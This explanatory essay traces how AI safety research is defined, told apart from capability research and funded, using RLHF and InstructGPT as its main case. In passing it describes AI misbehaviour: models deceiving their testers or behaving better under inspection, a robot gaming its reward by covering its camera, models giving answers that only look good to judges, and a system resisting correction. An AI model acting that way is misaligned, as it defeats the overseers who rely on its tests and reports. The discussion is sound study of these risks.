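# Integrating AI Safety Research with Capability Research, and Safety's Share of the Field

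## What separates safety research from capability research?

Capability research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, errors, or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Companies, funders and governments now face the open questions of how closely the two kinds of researchers should work together and how much of the field should be safety work.

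A team that designs a neural network that reaches the same accuracy with less training data is doing capability research. A team that tests whether a chatbot will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and looks for a way to stop it, is doing safety research. Both teams may work for the same developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Both need compute, the computing power from chips, data centers and electricity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast such companies should move, divides a developer's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so compute used for one is unavailable for the others.

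Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives the usual reason for looking inside: many researchers doubt that watching a model's behavior is enough, since a sufficiently capable model might deceive the people who test it.

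Some work counts as both safety and capability research, and the standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Finally, the original model answers new requests, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that the reward model scores highly.

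*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text fluently but often didn't do what the user asked. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI's alignment team did this work and presented it as alignment research, though a customer could reasonably have seen it as just a better product.

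Aligning a system can take extra time and money or reduce its performance, and researchers call this the alignment tax. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the last stage of training. The supervised and reinforcement learning stages for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the compute that GPT-3 itself had needed. Other methods have a larger alignment tax. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's abilities in a chosen high-risk domain, as an effective way to make models safer that also sacrifices some good uses of the same abilities. For example, a model that cannot help anyone build a pathogen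 may also be less helpful to someone developing a vaccine.

### How two communities formed

Early worries about advanced AI came mostly from outside machine learning. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) traces AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who asked whether a machine more intelligent than people might end human civilization. Few people who built AI systems worked on the subject, though the AAAI, the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09.

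The two groups also thought in different terms. Ngo (2026) recalls in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that machine learning researchers expected an engineer to set a system's goal by writing a reward function, a formula that scores the system's actions. Alignment writers talked about giving a machine an instruction in ordinary language, which hardly made sense in the machine learning framework of the time.

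Between 2014 and 2016, three publications tried to bring safety concerns into the AI field. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the outcome of machine superintelligence could be extremely good or catastrophic, and that alignment research therefore had to come first. One chapter dealt with races in which several teams close to success skimp on precautions to win. It relied on a simple model in which safety reduces performance. *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on the book, includes an early objection from the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He doubted that safety and capability were so separate in practice, because customers might reward careful companies and a system that works alongside people all day might need both.

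The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, followed with an open letter in January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) observed that AI research had so far dealt largely with techniques that were neutral about their purpose, and asked for work on making systems robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The list of signatories mattered as much as the text. The first 70 or so included all three founders of DeepMind, the president of the AAAI and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, along with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk. Within days, Elon Musk, who had signed, gave $10 million for research grants, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported.

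*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, supplied what the letter lacked, a list of experiments that a machine learning researcher could start immediately. Its running example was a cleaning robot. The robot should not damage its surroundings while it cleans or game its reward function, for example by covering its camera so that it sees no dirt. It should also respect wishes that are impractical to check often, try new behavior without making disastrous moves, and cope when its surroundings differ from those it trained in. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

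Ngo took part in the push to recast alignment ideas in machine learning's concepts, and he now calls it a significant mistake. He says alignment researchers lost time and sometimes confused themselves, though he grants that machine learning researchers made the ideas more precise. This is one participant's recollection. *Mind the Gap!* gives a more favorable account, in which alignment, interpretability and the control of harmful behavior all grew as technical fields out of the 2016 agenda.

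### Intention, problem or effect

Once safety research had moved into the same companies and conferences as capability research, people needed a way to tell the two apart. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that the distinction matters because a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, which projects receive funding and which experts governments consult.

They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They reject two narrower usages. Many researchers reserve the term for catastrophes that future systems might cause, while others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates their likelihood. The first usage separates problems that share a cause. For example, a language model produces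 hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the contents of its training text. The second leaves out theoretical work that almost everyone regards as central, such as research on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power. They conclude that AI companies should not keep an "ethics" team apart from a "safety" team.

Their further claim, that this broad definition would itself reduce harm, is less convincing. They compare three imaginary research communities and conclude that the one with the broad definition does best. But they stipulate that its members rank projects solely by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and any community that did this would do well. A real community with a broad definition might still favor whatever is easiest to publish. They also address the worry that catastrophic risks would receive less attention. They answer that work on these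 risks will keep its priority if it deserves it, but they suspect it deserves no more priority than the rest. This offers little reassurance to readers who rate those risks higher.

Even if researchers agreed on intention, they could still disagree about which harms count. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm and leaves deliberate misuse to the field of security. *Risk of What* favors including psychological harm but warns that including harms to society as a whole would take safety engineering beyond what its methods can handle. *Contesting AI Safety*, an essay from Tech Policy Press, describes the term as a "boundary object", which separate communities can use without agreeing on what it means. The vagueness may have lasted because it suits people who want to cooperate and causes trouble mainly for those trying to measure how much safety research there is.

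Researchers who classify hundreds of thousands of papers can't interview every author, so they go by the problem each paper studies. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. This includes work on robustness to unusual or malicious inputs, explainability, alignment, unwanted bias and the monitoring of systems in use. It excludes general gains in accuracy or efficiency, even though these may make a system more reliable, and most work on privacy. Policy research is also unlikely to qualify. ETO staff labeled a sample of articles by these rules, then ETO built software to apply the same judgments to the whole literature. The main advantage of this method is consistency. ETO warns that its numbers are estimates and that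 its definition is broad by design, so readers concerned only with the long-term dangers of advanced systems may have a different set of papers in mind.

Defining safety research by its effect seems to get closer to what matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Technical safety research extends the "safety range", roughly the level of capability that people can handle safely, while other frontier research moves the "capability frontier". Problems arise when the frontier moves beyond the safety range. On this view, a project is safety research if it extends the range, regardless of its intent.

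Richard Ngo, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks projects cannot be sorted this way. His *Defining alignment research* (2024) argues that alignment and capability are properties of AI systems, and that the terms don't apply well to research. The effects of research are hard to foresee because important findings tend to be useful in many areas. Interpretability, for example, can help people both inspect a model and draw more capable behavior out of it. MIRI kept some of its theoretical work secret because it feared the work would advance capabilities. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Yudkowsky considers most existing alignment research useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano has defended the development of RLHF, which he helped originate. Ngo also points out that most machine learning research, which he calls "applications research", improves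 performance on some narrow task and does little for either alignment or general capability.

Andrew Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, goes further and argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and for what. An AI system that obeys its user can help that user build an unsafe one, and a truthful system can answer the user's questions about how to do it. Tools that let developers understand their models also let them build the next model sooner. Critch also argues that faster progress is not always more dangerous, since a long delay might leave so much unused computing power that a later system could improve abruptly.

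Part of this argument is long established in other industries. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reports that system safety specialists have held for decades that nobody can make a system safe through software design alone, without considering its users and the institutions around it. Critch's examples show that people can misuse any safety result, but not that a given result does more harm than good. A method that makes models obey may still lower the expected harm if a system that nobody can direct is the more likely danger. But his argument does count against defining safety research by its effects, because the same paper could then be safety research at one company and capability research at another.

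Ngo instead classifies research by its methods. He asks whether a project concentrates on a model's worst behavior or its average behavior, and whether it studies the model's internal reasoning or only its outputs. Alignment research tends toward worst-case behavior and internal reasoning, while capability research tends toward average behavior and outputs, with simply making models larger as its central example. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, draws a similar contrast between standards of proof. Mainstream AI researchers show that a system can do something and report its average performance. Alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure, and the 0.1 percent of cases where it fails matter more to them than a score of 99.9 percent.

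The test is attractive, but much existing work would fail it. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. With ten papers and one coder, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent, but even 69 percent would leave many self-described alignment papers outside the area Ngo treats as central. A reader also objected, in a reply to Ngo, that a paper may examine a model's internals and still report only that changing some setting improved performance. Ngo called the placement of particular subfields subjective, and by 2026 he had put "alignment research" on a list of concepts he considers too vague or confused to support clear thinking.

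### One method under each definition

InstructGPT is safety research if we classify work by its intention. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they wanted to align AI systems with human intentions and hoped for methods that would carry over to far more capable systems. But they also noted that companies routinely fine-tune models on human data so that the models perform well in the company's own product. An engineer who followed the same three steps for that reason would be doing capability or applications research, with much the same code.

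Classifying research by the problem it studies gives a more stable answer, though not a unanimous one. ETO's list includes alignment with human intentions, so the researcher's and the engineer's projects could both qualify if each wrote a paper focused on it. The narrower definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* covers the attempt to stop a model from making things up, but not an attempt to stop people from using it for fraud. The classification is less clear under Ngo's scheme, which places RLHF in the engineering row, halfway between average-case and worst-case work, and so nearer to capability research than to alignment research. The study's main measurement fits that placement because it was an average, the rate at which people preferred one model's answers to another's.

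Judged by its effects, InstructGPT had mixed results for safety. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, it invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. But when researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size, because it had learned to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that better instruction-following makes models easier to misuse, and Ngo adds that RLHF made them better at carrying out tasks coherently. Whether the work improved safety overall depends on the users, what competitors did with the method, and how much weight one gives to systems that did not yet exist in 2022.

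### A working definition

Below, safety research means research whose purpose is to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error or the pursuit of unintended goals. This definition is narrower than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, because the harm must be serious, and wider than the catastrophe usage, because the harm need not be a catastrophe or lie in the future. The main reason to define safety research by its purpose rather than its effect is that this leaves open whether it speeds up capabilities. If only work that made the world safer counted, part of the answer would be true by definition. Researchers can also state their purpose before they know how their work will turn out. The definition's weakness is that anyone can claim a good purpose, and companies have commercial reasons to do so.

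But nobody measures purpose directly, so people who estimate safety's share of the field use substitutes, such as a paper's topic, the name of a researcher's team, or the label on a budget line. Each substitute counts some work that the definition excludes and misses some that it includes. An RLHF project might count as safety in a survey of papers and as product development in a company's accounts.

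Safety's share depends just as much on which papers the total includes. In a hypothetical year with 50 safety papers, 150 papers on making general-purpose models more capable, and 800 that apply known methods to narrow tasks, safety's share is 5 percent of all the papers, but 25 percent if the papers on narrow tasks are left out. Ngo calls some popular comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capability researchers very misleading because they count applications research as capability research.

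## Why should safety and capability researchers work closely together?

"Working closely" can mean several arrangements. A safety researcher can work at a developer, in the same office as the people who train its models. She can work at a university and have access to the developer's models, either as an ordinary customer or on better terms. Or she can just read capability researchers' papers, attend their conferences and argue with them. People who favor collaboration usually give one or more of five reasons, which don't all support the same arrangement.

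### Fit

A safety method helps only if it works on the systems that developers actually build. Predicting how those systems will behave is very hard without studying them closely, so the people who invent safety methods need to know the systems well.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of the company's research strategy, defends this view with examples from the history of neural networks. For a long time, many researchers assumed on theoretical grounds that a network might get stuck during training in a local minimum, a setting that no small adjustment improves even though much better settings exist. Anthropic cites this as a case of theorists focusing on the wrong problem. Meanwhile, they did not anticipate adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. The company concludes that people who reason without experiments will worry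 about problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers the possibility that engineers might be able to invent or install some necessary part of a safety mechanism only after the rest of the system is highly developed. In his example, this work takes six months after everything else is running. Safety researchers would then need that particular system, as well as general knowledge of neural networks, and its developer would have to hold it back while they worked.

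But close knowledge of today's systems can also mislead people about future ones. Anthropic concedes that solving every problem seen in current models would not justify assuming that the same solutions will work later. Some problems may arise only when a system understands its own situation or can successfully deceive people. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, an interview transcript, Shah says his safety team at Google DeepMind often plans for three months to five years ahead. Systems three months away will probably resemble today's, but those five years away may not, so the argument for fitting safety methods to current systems is strongest for methods meant for the next model or two.

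### Access

Some dangerous failures may appear only in the most capable models. Few people outside the organizations that develop these models can train them or examine their internals, so some safety researchers have to work at those organizations.

Anthropic calls the need for research on frontier models a major reason for its existence. Its most serious concerns might arise only with systems close to human ability, and it doubts that anyone can make progress on them without such systems. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. Another is debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge. Researchers also need to know how a method's results change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the company expects that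 only work on large models can produce compelling evidence of it.

Ordinary customers send text to a model through an interface and get text back. Anthropic considers this insufficient for research on interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and concludes that a group doing such work must develop its own models. The reason doesn't fully support the conclusion, because interpretability researchers need a model's parameters but don't need to have trained the model. A developer could publish the parameters or lend them to a university team. The team would have no control over how the model was trained, and if the parameters were only lent, it would depend on the developer's goodwill.

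Other alignment researchers agree that frontier models are worth studying but don't think anyone should make models more capable to study safety sooner. Nobody understands the present models well, so safety researchers have plenty to do at the current scale, and more capable models will arrive without their help.

A safety-minded company may not gain any time for safety research by building models faster. Suppose a certain failure will first appear in a model due in year 6, and the first model that could cause a disaster through this failure is due in year 10. Researchers have four years to study the failure. If the company speeds up the whole sequence by a year, they still have four years, but researchers whose work doesn't depend on the earlier model have a year less. The company gains time for safety only if it brings the earlier model forward without also bringing forward the dangerous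 one.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The company also generally doesn't publish its capability research, to avoid speeding up the field. Whether such restraint works depends on how much competitors learn anyway. This is part of the problem of capability externalities, the unintended gains in capability that safety work can produce.

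Much of Anthropic's research program supports the case for working at the current scale. Its interpretability researchers had early successes with small language models, including finding a mechanism that seems to drive much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. To study traits such as deception, the company planned to train them deliberately into models too weak to be dangerous, and it ruled out such experiments on models capable of serious harm.

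Constitutional AI and debate are harder cases, since researchers could not have tested them properly on small models. But if a method needs a model of a certain size, it can still be tested at that size after the frontier has moved on, when more people can afford to do so. Failures that are new at the frontier remain a problem, because someone has to look for them before the model is widely used. Anthropic fears that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier. That is a good reason to give them access to the newest models, but not to build those models sooner.

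### What outsiders can contribute

If access matters, developers could give it to outsiders as well as to their own staff. Bostrom considered this when he asked more broadly whether greater openness in AI development would be good for the world. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms. He judged its long-term effects by whether they would help with alignment, which he called the control problem, and help ensure that whoever commands advanced systems uses them for the common good.

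Secrecy stops outside experts from improving either the safety or the capability of a developer's system, but Bostrom gives two reasons why their help might matter more for safety. First, people can probably deceive themselves about the safety of a system they are building more easily than about its abilities, because tests of ability give more objective feedback. Second, outsiders who don't share the group's hopes can correct its optimism. He compares this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which epidemiologists, who are a little further from the work, debate with flu researchers whether the experiments are wise.

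His other reason is that safety is a public good. A developer's staff have private reasons to work on capability, such as the company's profits, and a disinterested outsider does not. So outside help may go disproportionately to safety.

Bostrom offers the point about bias as speculation, without measurements to support it. He also admits exceptions. Outsiders may prefer capability work because it is more fun or shows off their skill better. If a team is unusually altruistic, less conscientious outsiders could dilute its concern for safety. He adds in a footnote that most groups will regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are, so they could easily use this exception as an excuse.

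Openness also has drawbacks for safety. Safety researchers are likely to share their work anyway, so a general move toward openness would speed up capability research more than safety research. Bostrom considers this a fairly weak effect. He worries more that shared code would help competitors catch up with the leader. In a close race, a developer that spends six months on a safety mechanism, or accepts one that makes its system a hundred times slower, may lose its lead to a less careful rival.

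He therefore recommends that developers share safety techniques and information about risks, and let outside researchers contribute if this doesn't disclose too much sensitive information. This is sensible for methods that can be described in a paper. It is harder for interpretability, because outsiders would need the model's parameters, and anyone who has those can also run the model.

### Adoption

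A safety method protects nobody until a developer uses it. Developers are more willing to use methods that their own staff helped to make and that require little money or time and barely reduce performance. Safety researchers who want their methods used should therefore develop them with the people who build the products.

Shah holds the first part of this view. In another interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he explains that it isn't enough for humanity to know how to align AI models, because managers at AI companies must also choose the right methods and know how to apply them in practice. Anthropic likewise thinks that safety research alone is insufficient and that someone must build an organization that can quickly put the latest results into real systems. It also hopes that developers will invest more in safety when alignment methods make a model more valuable to customers.

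InstructGPT is the obvious example. OpenAI's own alignment team made it cheaply, and raters liked it. But we can't tell from this one case which of these advantages mattered most.

The later history of RLHF suggests that a method's usefulness and low cost may matter more than who invented it. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, lists RLHF among its past and present work and considers it a foundation for Constitutional AI and debate. The method evidently spread from one company to another, perhaps helped by people who made the same move, since several members of Anthropic's founding team had earlier led the effort to train GPT-3 at OpenAI. Bostrom had already identified the movement of staff and interns as an important way that ideas spread between developers. If that is how RLHF spread, inside experience still matters, but the experts don't all have to stay at the company that first used the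 method.

A developer can't assume that its competitors will follow its example. In his critical notes, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak objects that Anthropic never explains why other developers would pay attention to the safety work it publishes. He also finds no discussion of incentives, although the company, its funders and its employees would all face enormous ones to go faster.

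A more serious problem is that the easiest methods to adopt are not necessarily the safest. A researcher who works closely with a product team learns which proposals the team will accept. The team will probably accept a filter that adds a fraction of a second to each answer, but probably not a six-month delay for further tests, especially if a rival is about to release its own model. If researchers choose projects by their chances of adoption, they may neglect demanding measures even when nothing less demanding would work. Pressure from an employer can make this worse, but it could happen without any pressure, because people like to see their work used.

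Collaboration is a good way to get safety methods with a low alignment tax into use. A method with a high alignment tax will probably also need other support, such as a rule that puts the same burden on every competitor.

### Design

In other branches of engineering, safety is part of the design from the beginning, because adding it afterwards is expensive or impossible. AI systems are engineered products too, so the people who design them should treat safety as part of their job, and safety researchers should take part in the design.

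AI development is often compared to bridge building. 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, explains the comparison in its introduction to an interview with Pushmeet Kohli, then a principal scientist at DeepMind. Stability is central to building a bridge, so the builders don't leave it to a few specialists in bridges not falling down. In Kohli's view, robustness and reliability are just as central to AI. According to the same page, Stuart Russell has suggested retiring the term "AI safety research" altogether if this view is right. Bensinger's *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* reproduces a summary by the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, who says that everyone in the field has to give these problems some attention because they appear throughout the development of machine learning systems.

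Kohli's own research is an example of this. He looks for efficient ways to build an "adversary" that searches for the inputs on which a model fails worst, so that DeepMind can find rare failures before deploying the model. He also works on training models to meet a specification and on formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) traces formal verification to methods for checking ordinary software and hardware, and compares research on AI reliability to the concern for reliability in aviation and nuclear power.

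The comparison is weaker where engineers lack a theory of what they are building. An engineer can calculate roughly how much weight a bridge will bear from its drawings and the known strength of its steel, but nobody can calculate from the design of a large neural network how it will answer a request it has never received. The network's behavior depends on parameters set in training, which no engineer chooses individually.

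In his closing words at an event in Paris, Stuart Russell said that nobody has the faintest idea how these AI systems do what they do, and "I don't know how you stop these things from misbehaving." Chambers (2024) quotes him in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a message to a system safety mailing list, and comments that AI companies are ignoring fifty years of experience in building safety-critical systems.

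Both may be right, because some of that experience applies without a theory of neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists planned audits, standardized documentation, several independent defenses against the same failure, and safety margins. A company can adopt all of these for a system it doesn't understand. But the report also describes an approach in which engineers must provide evidence that a system is safe when it operates as intended, which is much harder without a theory. Kohli's adversary can find a failure, but if it finds none, it may have searched in the wrong places. Formal verification could give a firmer answer, but someone must first state precisely what the system should and shouldn't do.

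Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that some authors who compare AI safety to safety engineering claim only that AI developers should apply that field's lessons. This claim can hold even though no theory tells designers which choices will make a model safe. But safety specialists are still necessary, because some people need to spend all their time looking for such a theory.

AI systems differ from bridges in two further ways. A sufficiently capable model might behave better while it is being inspected, which a bridge can't do. And a model that fails disastrously once in ten million uses may sell very well until that failure happens, whereas a bridge that can't stand up is useless to its owner. Customers will push developers to fix frequent failures, but they are less likely to push for research on failures they have never seen.

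Russell's own solution is to build a different kind of system. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of his research, he describes "well-founded" AI, where people can rigorously understand how a system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell proposes that designers make a machine uncertain about its true objective. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist interference, whereas an uncertain one has a reason to defer to a person's correction, because it can treat the correction as information about what people want.

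This plan builds safety fully into the design rather than patching it in later, but it conflicts with the argument from fit. Russell hopes to redirect effort away from the huge systems that technology companies now build. Someone who follows him would work closely with the designers of a rival kind of AI, and might have little to offer Anthropic or OpenAI. If large neural networks remain dominant, much of that work may not fit the systems in use.

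### Norms and talent

Concern about safety spreads through contact between researchers, and safety research needs people with many of the same skills as capability research. Hostility toward capability researchers would make them less willing to listen, and some companies might stop funding safety teams or giving them access to models. Safety researchers should therefore stay on good terms with the rest of the field.

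The Research Culture Principle, one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, expresses this idea in general terms, calling for a culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among AI researchers and developers. For *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, Conn (2017) interviewed researchers and ethicists about the principle. All of them agreed with it, and most of their doubts were about how to put it into practice.

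Joshua Greene, a professor at Harvard, valued early cooperation because he wanted norms and institutions in place before anyone had a strong incentive to ignore them. Shahar Avin, of the Cambridge center CSER, thought the way to encourage cooperation was to discuss the risks with both established researchers and students. He said skilled AI researchers were in such demand that they could set conditions on their salaries, the openness of their work and their choice of projects. If enough of them cared about safety, they could demand it of their employers. Bostrom had similarly observed that companies seeking the best young researchers have a reason to let them publish.

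Others were less sure that such a culture would spread. Susan Craw, a professor at Robert Gordon University, expected the principle to work better in universities, where competitive advantage matters less than it does in companies. Susan Schneider of the University of Connecticut feared that some organizations, including governments, wouldn't follow it, and suggested that regulators might deal with the domestic ones. Patrick Lin, a professor at California Polytechnic State University, doubted that there was an AI community at all. He saw no common identity among programmers, roboticists, data scientists and others, which would make a common culture hard to build. John Havens, who directed an initiative on AI ethics at the engineering association IEEE, proposed a practical next step, which was for ethicists and manufacturers to tell each other what information they need.

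The principle is also weak because, as Conn notes, it doesn't distinguish cooperation on safety from cooperation on AI development. Lin expected a cooperative culture both to speed up research and to help avoid a race. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would welcome help avoiding a race but not faster research.

There is some precedent for researchers restraining themselves. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, Russell praises the geneticists who met at an earlier Asilomar workshop in the 1970s, when genetic engineering was new. They agreed on strict safety rules for their experiments and ruled out any that modified the human genome. Greene and Avin hope AI researchers will also limit their own field. But Russell thinks such agreements are harder to maintain now, because there are more scientists and some countries have fewer moral objections.

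Russell also gives examples on the other side. Ernest Rutherford, one of the most famous nuclear physicists of his time, repeatedly denied that anyone could ever release the energy of the atom, and Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after his last denial. Russell finds some of his own colleagues similarly defensive about the risks of AI, and says AI companies generally prefer not to discuss risk because they don't want people to associate their brands with killer robots. These experts already worked closely with their subject. Contact with people who are worried about it, together with some freedom to act on what they say, may make the difference.

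Contact between the two groups has also brought very able people who care about safety into capability research. Anthropic recounts that members of its founding team developed scaling laws, which predict how a model improves as its size and training data grow, and then led the training of GPT-3. These people cared enough about safety to found a company around it, after doing some of the most important capability research of the period. Contact may also have made capability researchers more concerned about safety, but nobody has shown which effect is larger.

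The warning against hostility also fails to distinguish insulting individual researchers from supporting legal limits on what companies may build. Insults would probably lose potential allies and gain little, but supporting legal limits is compatible with good personal relations, even if the companies dislike it. Anthropic itself says that if safety proves nearly impossible to achieve, the right course could include halting AI progress while safety research continues, so taking that position does not make a safety researcher an enemy of everyone who trains models.

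### Which arguments require a job at a developer?

Only the arguments about adoption and design imply that a developer needs safety expertise on its staff. For adoption, someone in the company has to know a method well enough to apply it, though its inventor can work elsewhere. For design, someone with safety expertise has to take part in decisions about a system before its builders settle them. The design argument applies at least as much to capability researchers, who would have to treat safety as part of their own work rather than leave it to another team.

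The access argument is that safety researchers need access to frontier models, including their parameters for interpretability or fine-tuning. Employees can get this access most easily, but a developer could give an outside team the same permissions under contract. If Bostrom is right that builders deceive themselves about safety, outsiders with such access should have a say in judging whether a system is safe, even when employees know the system better.

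To make safety methods fit the systems being developed, safety researchers will usually need only contact with capability researchers and access to reasonably recent models. The exception is Bostrom's case of a safety mechanism that engineers can finish only on the completed system. Its designers would need that system and time to work on it. For the argument from norms and talent, contact alone is enough. A university researcher who never works for a developer can still discuss risks at a conference or supervise a student who later joins one.

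## Does safety research speed up capabilities?

Safety research can speed up capabilities in two ways. A safety technique may make models generally better at tasks, for instance because a model that can identify what people want also gives them better answers. Or it may remove a fault that was keeping a model off the market. The model can't do anything new, but people buy it, investors put more money into AI, and developers spend some of that money on more capable models.

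*Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from an online textbook on AI safety, recommends differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Under this approach, a project that advances safety a great deal and capability only slightly is acceptable, despite its capability externalities. But one change often increases both safety and danger. In the textbook's example, a more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful answers, but its improved reasoning may also make it better at deceiving people.

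### What RLHF did for GPT-3

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses RLHF to illustrate how a country that does safety research with a rival may also improve the performance of the rival's models.

The InstructGPT experiment gives a fairly good idea of the size of the gain, because Ouyang and colleagues built every version on GPT-3 and varied only what they did to it afterwards. They compared GPT-3 alone, GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples of the desired behavior, a version trained only to imitate contractors' answers, and the full RLHF version. They tested these on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training.

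Contractors liked the answers better at each step. At the largest size, they preferred the RLHF version 85 percent of the time over plain GPT-3 and 71 percent of the time over GPT-3 with the better prompt. In a separate comparison, they preferred the RLHF version to the imitation-only version about 73 percent of the time. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

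Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make a model helpful than a hundredfold increase in its size. They added that, at least for OpenAI customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

There is less evidence that RLHF gave GPT-3 new abilities. GPT-3 could already summarize code and follow instructions in other languages if the user worded the prompt carefully, while InstructGPT often did so when simply asked. On some tests of reading comprehension and translation, InstructGPT remained worse than GPT-3. Much of its advantage seems to have come from matching what customers wanted. Contractors preferred InstructGPT almost four times out of five to versions of GPT-3 that the team instead trained on two large collections of academic language tasks. Those collections favor easily scored tasks such as classification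 and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

The answer for RLHF depends on whether "capability" means the best a skilled user can get from a model or what an ordinary user gets on the first attempt. RLHF greatly improved what ordinary users got, but there is little sign that it did the same for skilled users. Since ordinary users are most of the market, the case that RLHF had a capability externality rests mainly on its effects on deployment and investment.

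### ChatGPT and the dispute over RLHF

The success of ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF that OpenAI released in late 2022, made the dispute much sharper. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the technique at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He recalls that most machine learning researchers he had talked to before that work thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgments, so they took no interest in the deeper problems with the idea. For example, a model may learn to give answers that look good to a human judge but aren't. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could study such failures in real systems and develop better methods. Debate and other more ambitious proposals need many of the same technical components.

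Christiano also thinks the harm was small. Imitation learning worked nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF mattered little to developers' income at the time. As RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. Holding it back might not have gained much time either, because people would have underestimated AI systems for longer and then reacted more abruptly when they noticed their mistake. His guess, which he calls a wild one, is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

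Part of his argument applies to safety research in general. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, and most are not trying to make models more capable, so their accidental contribution to capability should be small. Suppose there are ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, all equally good at their jobs. If every safety researcher switched to capability research, capability effort would grow by only a tenth, and progress would probably grow by less, because each extra person tends to add less. What safety researchers contribute by accident should be smaller than what they would contribute by switching.

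This is a good argument about the average safety project, but a single unusual result could matter much more. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that RLHF was such a result. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. He later cited an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, faster than any earlier consumer application.

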